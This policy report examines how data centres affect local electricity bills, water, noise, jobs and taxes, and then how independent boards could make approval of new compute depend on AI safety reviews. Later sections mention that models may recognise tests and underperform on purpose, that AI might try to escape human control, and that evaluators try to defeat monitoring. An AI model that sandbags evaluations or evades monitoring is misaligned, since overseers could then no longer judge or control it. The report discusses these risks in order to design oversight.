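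## Who pays and who gains where data centres are built

Most planning decisions about data centres depend on local effects such as electricity bills, water, air pollution, noise, jobs and tax. Economists have studied the effect on bills closely but still disagree about it, and evidence on noise is limited.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

A large new customer can lower other people's electricity rates by sharing the utility's fixed costs, but it can also raise them. The grid operator has to run more expensive plants to meet the extra demand, and the most expensive plant running sets the wholesale price for all buyers. The utility may also need new lines and substations, which customers pay for over decades.

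*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) shows that electricity rates fall if each extra unit costs less to supply than the current average. This is likely where the grid has spare capacity, but less likely now that gas turbines and transformers are scarce.

The utility can also build for demand that never comes. Suppose a campus asks for 300 MW, and the utility spends $180 million on a substation and a line. Regulators let it collect $18 million a year for them. It charges the campus $60,000 a year for each megawatt of its peak demand, which would cover the whole cost at 300 MW. But the campus only ever draws 150 MW, perhaps because its owner lost a customer, so it pays $9 million. At the next rate review, the utility asks its other customers for the rest. If these are 150,000 households, the result depends on the contract:

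| What the campus must pay for | Campus pays per year | Households pay per year | Each household pays per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power it uses | $9 million | $9 million | $5.00 |
| At least 85% of the power it requested | $15.3 million | $2.7 million | $1.50 |
| All the power it requested | $18 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the last contract protects households only while it is in force. A line can stay in service for 40 years, and if the campus closes after 15, someone else pays for the remaining 25. Staged growth would help, since the utility could build for 150 MW first and see whether the campus used it before building more.

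### Bills up to 2024

Studies of household bills up to 2024 mostly find that data centres had little effect or lowered rates slightly. Bistline, Watten and Blanford compared American states from 2015 to 2024. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look better for bills than they are. To avoid this bias, the researchers used the 1947 plan for the highway network. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centres follow the cables, but the plan should not otherwise affect today's electricity rates after accounting for population and income.

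Watten and colleagues estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity cut household rates by 3.5%. That figure is a straight-line approximation, and their formula gives about 2.4% for an exact doubling. The plausible range is 1.4% to 12.1%, and the effect was about half as large from 2019 onwards. With the highway method, they also could not fully control for lasting differences between states.

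Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University compared household bills in 22,834 postcode areas across 24 states before and after data centres opened (*Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?*, New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). Bills were about $2 a month higher in areas with a data centre, but the gap shrank to 90 cents and was no longer statistically significant when he compared areas with similar earlier bills. Because utilities set rates across whole territories, he also compared territories and again found no clear effect. His data include few of the very large sites that companies are now building for AI.

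Wholesale price increases can shrink before they reach households. In a third study, Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that new data centres raised regional wholesale prices by $3.44 per MWh in the following year, according to NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from a think tank that argues against blaming data centres. But doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with only a 0.62% rise in household rates, less than $1 a month. The rise occurred mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, which are less able to protect themselves against wholesale price swings. The household figure is a correlation, so faster-growing areas might have seen higher rates anyway.

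Virginia has more data centres than any other US state. Its Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) concluded in 2024 that data centres there were paying the full cost of serving them. JLARC also warned that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

### Higher prices in PJM and Texas

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the region served by PJM, a grid operator that holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. Every winning plant receives the same price, so a small increase in demand can greatly raise costs for all customers. Suppose other customers need 100 GW at $50 per megawatt per day. If data centres add 5 GW and push the price to $200, the other customers' cost rises from $5 million to $20 million a day, while the data centres pay $1 million.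 The owners of existing plants receive the extra $15 million.

PJM's actual price rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 in one auction and later reached $333. It would have reached nearly $530 without a temporary price cap, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review funded by Google's philanthropic arm. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions to existing and forecast data centres. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the effect at $11.11 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of the wholesale cost of power. A household that uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount.

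This figure excludes any effect on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). But data centres did not cause all of the increase in PJM's costs. Total wholesale costs rose by $38 per MWh from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and energy accounted for $23 of that, with a sharp spike in January.

Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion was for capacity to serve sites not yet built, as Utility Dive reported. Some of these sites may never be built. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts, and a separate emergency purchase of power that PJM had planned at 6,800 MW could shrink to as little as 630 MW, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay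 its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

Modelling also suggests that building more data centres could raise power prices. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated the cheapest way to run American power plants hour by hour, with and without data centres. They estimate that existing sites have raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, and that prices could rise by 20% with moderate construction through 2028 or 50% with very heavy use. Their model does not let regions trade more power in response, and household bills include many costs besides wholesale power.

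*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data centres would add to household electricity costs in Texas. It models 371 announced projects with 38.9 GW of demand by 2030, though nobody knows how many will open, and allows companies to build new power plants and lines to serve them. In the model, household costs from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $14 a month for a household using 29 kWh a day. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh depending on which year's weather was used.

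These findings conflict less than they seem to. Studies that find lower or unchanged bills measure what households paid in years when most grids had spare capacity. Those that find increases mostly concern wholesale markets, recent shortages or projects still to come. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) reports that growing demand has coincided with lower prices nationally, but that proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM. The national average is therefore a poor guide to household bills in PJM, and PJM's auctions are poor evidence about a state where one regulated utility owns its power plants and has spare capacity.

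### Water, air and noise

Data centres use little water relative to the national supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply. The power plants that generated their electricity used about 12 times as much.

Data centres can use a large share of a single town's water. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The city released the figure only after a legal dispute with a newspaper.

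Annual totals also don't show how much water a site uses on the hottest days, when a water company has least to spare. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. A 100 MW site that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.5 million litres a day, as much as about 3,200 American homes use. If it did so on only 60 days a year and used outside air the rest of the time, its average would be under 600,000 litres a day, but the water company would still need pipes and pumps for 3.5 million litres a day. Air-cooled chillers avoid most of this water use but need more electricity, which adds to demand on the grid.

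Air pollution depends heavily on whether a site burns fuel. The best-known measured case is xAI's Memphis site, which ran on gas turbines. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to show that peak nitrogen dioxide levels close to the site had risen by 79% after it opened. However, satellites measure the whole column of air rather than what people breathe, and the area has other industrial sources of pollution. Ground-level tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous concentrations, but they covered only two days and did not include ozone. Neither result shows how much residents' health has suffered, which would take years of ground measurements to determine.

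Data-centre noise fades with distance, so a national total would not be useful. JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's data centres were near homes. Their noise was usually too quiet to damage hearing or break local limits, but some residents found the constant hum hard to live with. Noise within the limits may still bother people partly because most limits use a scale that gives low-frequency sound less weight, as human hearing does. A hum of 65 decibels at 125 hertz counts as only about 49 on that scale, so it would meet a limit of 55 even if it kept someone awake. Separate limits for low frequencies would address this better than a cap on megawatts.

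### Jobs and tax

Most of the jobs come from construction. JLARC reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre in Virginia took 12 to 18 months to build, with up to 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and then employed about 50 people full-time. If the site averaged half its peak workforce for 18 months, construction would provide about 1,100 worker-years of employment, roughly as much as 22 years of operation. But 50 lasting jobs are few for a town with such a large building, and many of the builders will have come from elsewhere.

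Local tax revenue can be much larger. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's biggest concentration of data centres, and JLARC found that they provided 31% of the county's revenue. The county estimates that it collects $26 in tax from data centres for every dollar it spends on services for them. Its property tax rate fell from about $1.20 per $100 of value in 2013 to about $0.80 in 2025, which saves the owner of a $700,000 house about $2,800 a year. Rising house prices account for part of that cut.

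Loudoun's success would be hard to copy because it had an early lead in internet connections, and few counties will ever host as many sites. Much of the revenue also comes from a tax on computers, which lose value quickly. If a moratorium stopped owners from replacing old machines, as the Sanders bill's ban on upgrades might, this revenue would shrink even if every building stayed open.

The finances look worse for the state. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, which cost it $928 million in the 2023 financial year. JLARC estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs and added $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, including indirect effects, but that the state recovered only about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up. A county can therefore gain while the state loses. Kay and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gargano and Giacoletti, who found that state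 incentives do change where companies build, but without a matching rise in local technology jobs. Each state has a reason to offer a tax break if its neighbours do, but if they all do, much of the money goes to companies that would have built somewhere anyway.

### Remedies that need no cap

Many regulators now write special tariffs for large customers, usually combining a minimum payment with a long contract, a deposit and a fee for leaving early. The minimum payment also discourages speculative requests for power. After Ohio's 85% minimum took effect, requests to AEP Ohio dropped from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that developers had been reserving a lot of power they weren't sure they needed. It is too early to know whether the tariff has lowered household bills.

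A tariff that covers a data centre's own connection can still leave out costs further up the grid. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis which found that utilities in seven PJM states charged ratepayers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centres. They also describe contracts in which utilities may offer discounts to attract a company. Because these contracts are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the company covers the costs it creates. Company pledges to pay for power do not solve this unless regulators can see and enforce the terms.

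PJM's monitor proposes a separate auction in which data centres would buy their own capacity. In the invented auction above, other customers would keep paying $50, and the data centres would bid as much as they needed to secure 5 GW of new supply. PJM has tried a more limited version, the emergency purchase, but federal regulators, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of it (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

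Cutting data centres' power use at peak times could avoid the need for some new power plants and lines. Grids are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours and have spare capacity for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their use by 0.25% over the year, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. A company that can pause a training run would lose little, but a hospital's data centre could not simply stop. The estimate covers power plants more fully than local lines, which may reach capacity sooner. PJM's rules for cutting off large customers in a shortage are too new to have results.

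Data centres can also generate their own power. When Zhou and colleagues let companies in their model build gas plants beside the Texas sites, the increase in household costs fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh, mostly because wholesale prices rose less. The model put gas plants at 44 of 51 locations. Households across Texas would pay less than they would without these plants, but people living nearby would breathe more pollution.

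### What a slower pace would change

Slower growth would help most with wholesale and capacity prices, because power plants take longer to build than data centres. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. New supply faces many obstacles, and a cap would give it time to catch up. A cap would also reduce the pressure to run sites on temporary turbines.

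But a cap may reduce the rise in household costs by a smaller share than it reduces construction. In the Texas model, the full build-out raises wholesale costs for households by 1.12 cents per kWh and half of it raises them by 0.71 cents, so halving construction would remove only about a third of the increase. A cap would also delay construction jobs and local tax revenue. In a region with spare capacity, it could leave households with slightly higher rates than they would have without it.

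For water, noise and some grid costs, where data centres are built matters more than how fast they are built. Zhou and colleagues tested the same 5 GW of demand at different places in Texas without new infrastructure. The grid failed to supply about 35 gigawatt-hours in a season with the demand near Houston, compared with 18,700 at Childress, in the north of the state. A national cap that allowed a site at Childress and refused one at Houston would make shortages worse. Whether households pay for an unused substation depends on the contract, so even a slow-growing utility can pass the cost on to them if its contract is bad.

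A cap on new capacity would not reduce noise or pollution from sites that are already running, repeal a tax exemption, or change the prices that PJM's past auctions have set for the next few years. Many other causes of higher bills would also remain. In California, wildfire costs alone add roughly 4 cents per kWh, more than twice the increase from all 38.9 GW of new data centres in the Texas model.

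## Who should approve expansion: independent boards and their powers

Any scheme that releases data-centre capacity in blocks needs someone to decide when the next block may open. Government agencies decide this in Singapore and the grid operator does in Ireland, but neither considers whether the AI is safe. An oversight board independent of AI developers could do so by reviewing their projects, their models or both.

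### Choices in designing a board

A board's independence depends largely on who appoints its members and who pays them. Fixed terms protect members from political pressure only if the government cannot dismiss them early. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. An American board might therefore have less independence than its statute grants it.

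A board's funding can come from taxes, the company under review or a levy on the whole industry. Nuclear operators pay most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs through fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors or stop paying one they dislike.

By visiting a data centre, a board can confirm how much power it draws and what chips it holds. To judge whether a model is safe, the board also needs access to the model and its training records, and the freedom to question staff.

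A board could have any of four powers:

- **Advise.** It publishes an opinion, which the company can ignore.
- **Delay.** It holds up a project for a set time, after which the project goes ahead.
- **Refuse.** The project stops unless the company changes it or wins an appeal.
- **Revoke.** The company loses permission for capacity that is already running.

Revoking approval is the only power that addresses a danger that appears after a data centre opens, but it is also the most expensive to use, so a board would probably use it rarely.

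Companies will want a right of appeal. If the appeal body can reconsider the whole decision, it needs its own AI experts. A court that checks only whether the board followed the law and had evidence for its decision does not need them, but it may let a technical mistake stand.

### Existing and proposed bodies

The FINRA row in the table assumes that an AI regulator would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

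| Body | What it examines | Who appoints and pays | What it can inspect | Strongest power | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local planning authority | Buildings | Voters elect the council; taxes and application fees | Plans, site, environmental studies | Refuse | US courts or local appeal boards; the Planning Inspectorate in England |
| US state utility commission | Power supply to buildings | Governor, legislature or voters; usually fees on utilities | Utilities' accounts and contracts | Refuse rates, and often new plants or lines | Usually state courts |
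| Warner's Secure AI Act | Models | Federal government | Model weights and the software to run them | Advise, and fine companies that withhold access | The bill has no process for disputes over test results |
| Warner's Data Center Act | Buildings | States that opt in; no federal enforcer named | Reports on water, power and land | Fine companies for bad reports | Courts, presumably |
| FINRA-style regulator | Companies and models | Industry and public board members; industry fees | Members' records | Suspend or expel a member | Internal panel, then a federal agency, then courts |
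| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Companies' safety practices | Developers, presumably | Probably compliance with the law and the company's own safety plan | Report | No approval decision to appeal |
| METR at Anthropic | Models and safety practices | METR, mostly from donations; Anthropic grants access | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Publish | Anthropic decides what it may redact |

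None of these bodies examines both buildings and models. A planning officer can block a campus but cannot find out what the owner will train there. METR, which can study models, has no power to stop construction.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, covered both subjects in separate bills in July 2026. His Secure AI Act would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model at least 21 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. Under a White House order from June, developers can already volunteer a model for testing up to 30 days before release.

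The NSA would offer guidance, but the developer could ignore it. The bill does not say what happens if the 21 days end before testing is finished. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the standards agency NIST, but the board would only write the tests that determine which models the law covers. A model used only inside a company would apparently be exempt, because the duty applies before a model enters commerce.

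A developer that denied the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day warning. That minimum is about 0.05% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter.

Warner's Data Center Act would apply to sites of 25 MW or more, whether or not they run AI. Owners would have to report their expected water use, electricity use and backup power 180 days before opening, and non-disclosure agreements could not prevent this. The list of required disclosures does not include chips or models. The act would give no one the power to refuse a site, though a town could use the figures in its own decision. King & Spalding thinks the bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

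Leading AI companies have proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA to oversee safety standards. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and the law requires most brokerages to join. If an AI version were voluntary, a developer could leave after losing a case.

FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. An industry-run AI regulator with real power would probably need similar supervision. Without that supervision, the largest companies could write rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

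The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can expose a broken promise, but an annual audit may come months after the company has trained and replaced the model in question.

### Whether planners may refuse a data centre because of its AI

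An English council almost certainly could not lawfully refuse a data centre because of what its AI might do. An American council probably could not refuse a special permit on that ground, but its vote against a rezoning would often stand if it also had an ordinary planning reason. No court in either country seems to have ruled on this exact question, so these conclusions rely on cases about other kinds of development.

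English councils must follow their local development plan unless "material considerations" justify departing from it. In *Stringer v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court held that these considerations must relate to the use and development of land. The Supreme Court applied the principle strictly in *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019). A wind-turbine developer had offered part of its income to a community fund, and the court ruled that the council should not have counted the offer in the project's favour. The chance that a model trained in Slough will help someone attack a power grid years later seems at least as remote from the use of land there as the developer's offer was from the use of land for its turbine.

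Objectors could also cite *Newport County Borough Council v Secretary of State for Wales* (1998), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that public fear of a chemical waste plant could count in a planning decision even if it had no objective basis. But those residents feared a plant near their homes, whereas a dangerous AI model would be just as dangerous to a data centre's neighbours if a company trained it in Texas.

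*R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) is more helpful to objectors. The Supreme Court ruled that a council had to assess the emissions from burning a proposed well's oil, even though the burning would happen elsewhere. It reasoned that the oil was almost certain to be burned and that the emissions were easy to estimate. The court contrasted oil with steel, which has many possible uses that nobody can assess in advance, and computing is much more like steel. The ruling also did not oblige the council to refuse permission once it had assessed the emissions.

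A council that refused anyway would probably lose on appeal and might have to pay the developer's costs. It also could not approve the building on condition that nobody trained large models there, because conditions have to serve a planning purpose too.

American towns can rely on broader language. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld zoning as a way to protect public health, safety and general welfare, and an AI catastrophe would certainly harm all three. But zoning normally regulates how land is used, not who owns or occupies it, as New York's highest court held in *Dexter v. Town Board of Gates* (1975). A town can therefore treat data centres differently from warehouses, but it would find it much harder to justify treating an OpenAI data centre differently from an identical one for a bank.

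An American board deciding on a special permit must apply the criteria in the local ordinance and base its decision on evidence. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a city's refusal to permit a home for people with intellectual disabilities, partly because neighbours' unsupported fears were not a valid reason for a zoning decision. The case concerned equal protection, but state courts often reject permit refusals based on general fears. A board worried about AI would need evidence about the proposed site, but little can exist before anyone has trained a model there.

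Rezoning is different because it is a legislative vote, and courts usually uphold the council's decision if it had any reasonable ground. Council members who feared AI could vote no and cite noise. Courts are often reluctant to look for hidden motives. When the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), three justices declined in the lead opinion to examine the legislature's motives.

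If Congress regulated AI safety, it might limit local powers over data centres, as it limited state powers over nuclear plants. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants for economic reasons, but confirmed that radiation safety was a federal matter. A federal AI law with similar preemption would let towns refuse data centres over electricity costs but not over the risk of losing control of AI.

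Local planning is therefore a poor tool for governing AI. A council that wants to act on AI risk has to object on other grounds, such as noise or power use, and a developer can often resolve those objections with quieter fans or a better electricity contract. Parliament or a state legislature could add AI safety to the list of planning grounds, but every council would then need the expertise to judge it. It would make more sense to give that task to one national or state board and leave matters such as noise to local councils.

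### Who pays the evaluators

Amodei's plan for pacing relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. He later made them one of five principles for legislation, with risk assessments, audits, speed limits and pacing.

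Karpf thinks the comparison with banks fails because the government imposes bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He sees Anthropic's arrangement as closer to the one between Enron, an energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before both collapsed. He also objects that each part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise its promises when they become inconvenient.

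Pay is a large part of Karpf's argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, and may hesitate to criticise a future employer. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money is likely to come from people who have invested in the company.

Some AI evaluators already have ties to the industry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps such links across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator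 Forum. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an inspector of oil companies with the same connections.

METR's record is some evidence against capture, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. But an evaluator can be honest and still have no power to stop anything. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

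Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

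A levy would solve much of the pay problem. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, half a percent of its revenue would raise about $340 million a year, enough to pay 850 evaluators $400,000 each. A public body would collect the money and assign the evaluators, so the company could not replace one who criticised it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors are the model for embedded evaluators, moves inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. A one- or two-year ban on joining the inspected company would also help, though it would make recruitment harder.

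### What METR could establish inside Anthropic

Even an independent board may be unable to tell whether a company's AI is safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public evidence on how much outsiders can find out.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence, but it found its own tests of the model and the lack of reports of such automation more reassuring.

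In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might act against human wishes. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the reviewers trusted the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

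If models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do much harm, a board that releases computing capacity can take less reassurance from that safety as companies use more compute to make the models more capable.

Anthropic gave METR much better access from October. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, but it can still require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that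 the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers with better access therefore saw more, but the public could not check their reasoning. A board with legal powers could read the redacted evidence and keep it confidential, as bank regulators do, but residents and rival experts would still have to trust its judgement.

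Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" safety is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish as much evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outsiders could judge how good the evaluators are.

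If Cotra is right, a board set up now would have to make decisions before anyone had agreed on the tests. It could start with requirements that are easier to check, such as reporting every serious incident and giving evaluators access to unreleased models, though a company could meet all of these and still have a dangerous model.

### Expertise, delay and politics

Few people can evaluate frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies or have friends who do. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. She added that testing a model without the software around it can miss what the complete system can do. High pay would attract more experts, but training them takes time.

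A review also takes time, which may allow competitors to catch up. Legislators can set a deadline, but they have to decide what happens if the board misses it. Automatic approval would reward a company for sending its evidence late, while automatic refusal would give the board no reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is to start the review period only when the company has supplied everything on a published list, and then treat the project as approved if the board doesn't decide in time.

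Politicians could also misuse a power to refuse. An administration might hold up a company it disliked and approve a friendlier one with a worse safety record. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this because it has clashed with the Department of War. But protections against abuse can also make a board useless. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, objected that it would create "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Published tests, written reasons and a quick appeal would make favouritism easier to challenge without requiring near-certain proof of danger.

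### Releasing capacity after a safety review

A legislature could link the two subjects by making a safety certificate a condition of switching on new capacity. Suppose a company already uses 2 GW of data centres and wants to open another 500 MW. The process might run as follows:

1. The company lists all the capacity it uses, including rented sites, and its most capable models, including unreleased ones. It also explains what the new chips are for.
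2. Evaluators test the models, inspect training records and try to defeat the company's monitoring.
3. The board publishes its findings and decides within 60 days of receiving complete evidence.
4. If it approves, the utility may supply the power. The certificate sets the largest training run that it covers, and the company has to return before it exceeds that size.
5. If it refuses, the new site stays off, and the board explains what the company must change.

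The town and the grid operator would apply their own tests, separate from the safety review. Passing one test, such as model safety, would not make up for failing another, such as noise.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fair idea of the evidence a board would need, because it breaks the company's safety case into separate claims and lists weaknesses in them.

| What the board needs to know | Useful evidence | Main difficulty |
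|---|---|---|
| Whether models have dangerous abilities, including hidden ones | Tests on unreleased models, with records of their reasoning | A model may recognise a test or underperform on purpose |
| Whether models would act against human wishes | Training records, past incidents, and experiments that deliberately produce misaligned models | No settled way to measure it |
| Whether monitoring would catch them | Simulated attacks, and full records of real failures | Companies want to keep the details secret |
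| Whether a larger model would be safe too | Results from models of several sizes | Abilities and behaviour may change suddenly with scale |
| What the new chips will do | Records of compute use, which an auditor has checked | Staff could misclassify research |

Companies have already supplied some of this evidence. For the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Evidence about larger models is the most relevant and the hardest to get, because the company wants the new capacity partly to train a model that does not exist yet. The certificate in step 4 therefore covers only runs up to a stated size.

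An unreliable review can still reduce risk, but it also leads the board to refuse safe applications. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applications involve a dangerous model, and the review detects half of these but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The board would refuse 120 applications, 95 of them for safe models. It would approve 880, of which 25 would involve a dangerous model, so the risk per approved application would fall from 5% to 2.8%. Whether that reduction justifies 95 mistaken refusals depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, so a board should probably spend heavily on research on them in its first years.

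Refusing an expansion would also leave the company free to train models on its existing 2 GW of computing capacity. A board that found a dangerous model would therefore need the power to stop the company from training or using it, wherever it ran.

The building permit would then mainly be a way to pressure the company to produce evidence, and the pressure may be weak. At the profit assumed for the invented campus, a month's delay to 500 MW would cost $20 million, while Anthropic's recent revenue was more than $5 billion a month. The pressure would be greater if the chips were already installed, because each idle month would waste about $170 million if they cost $10 billion and lost their value evenly over five years. But the board would then find it harder to refuse, so it should complete its main review before the chips arrive and use the final check only to confirm that nothing important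 has changed.
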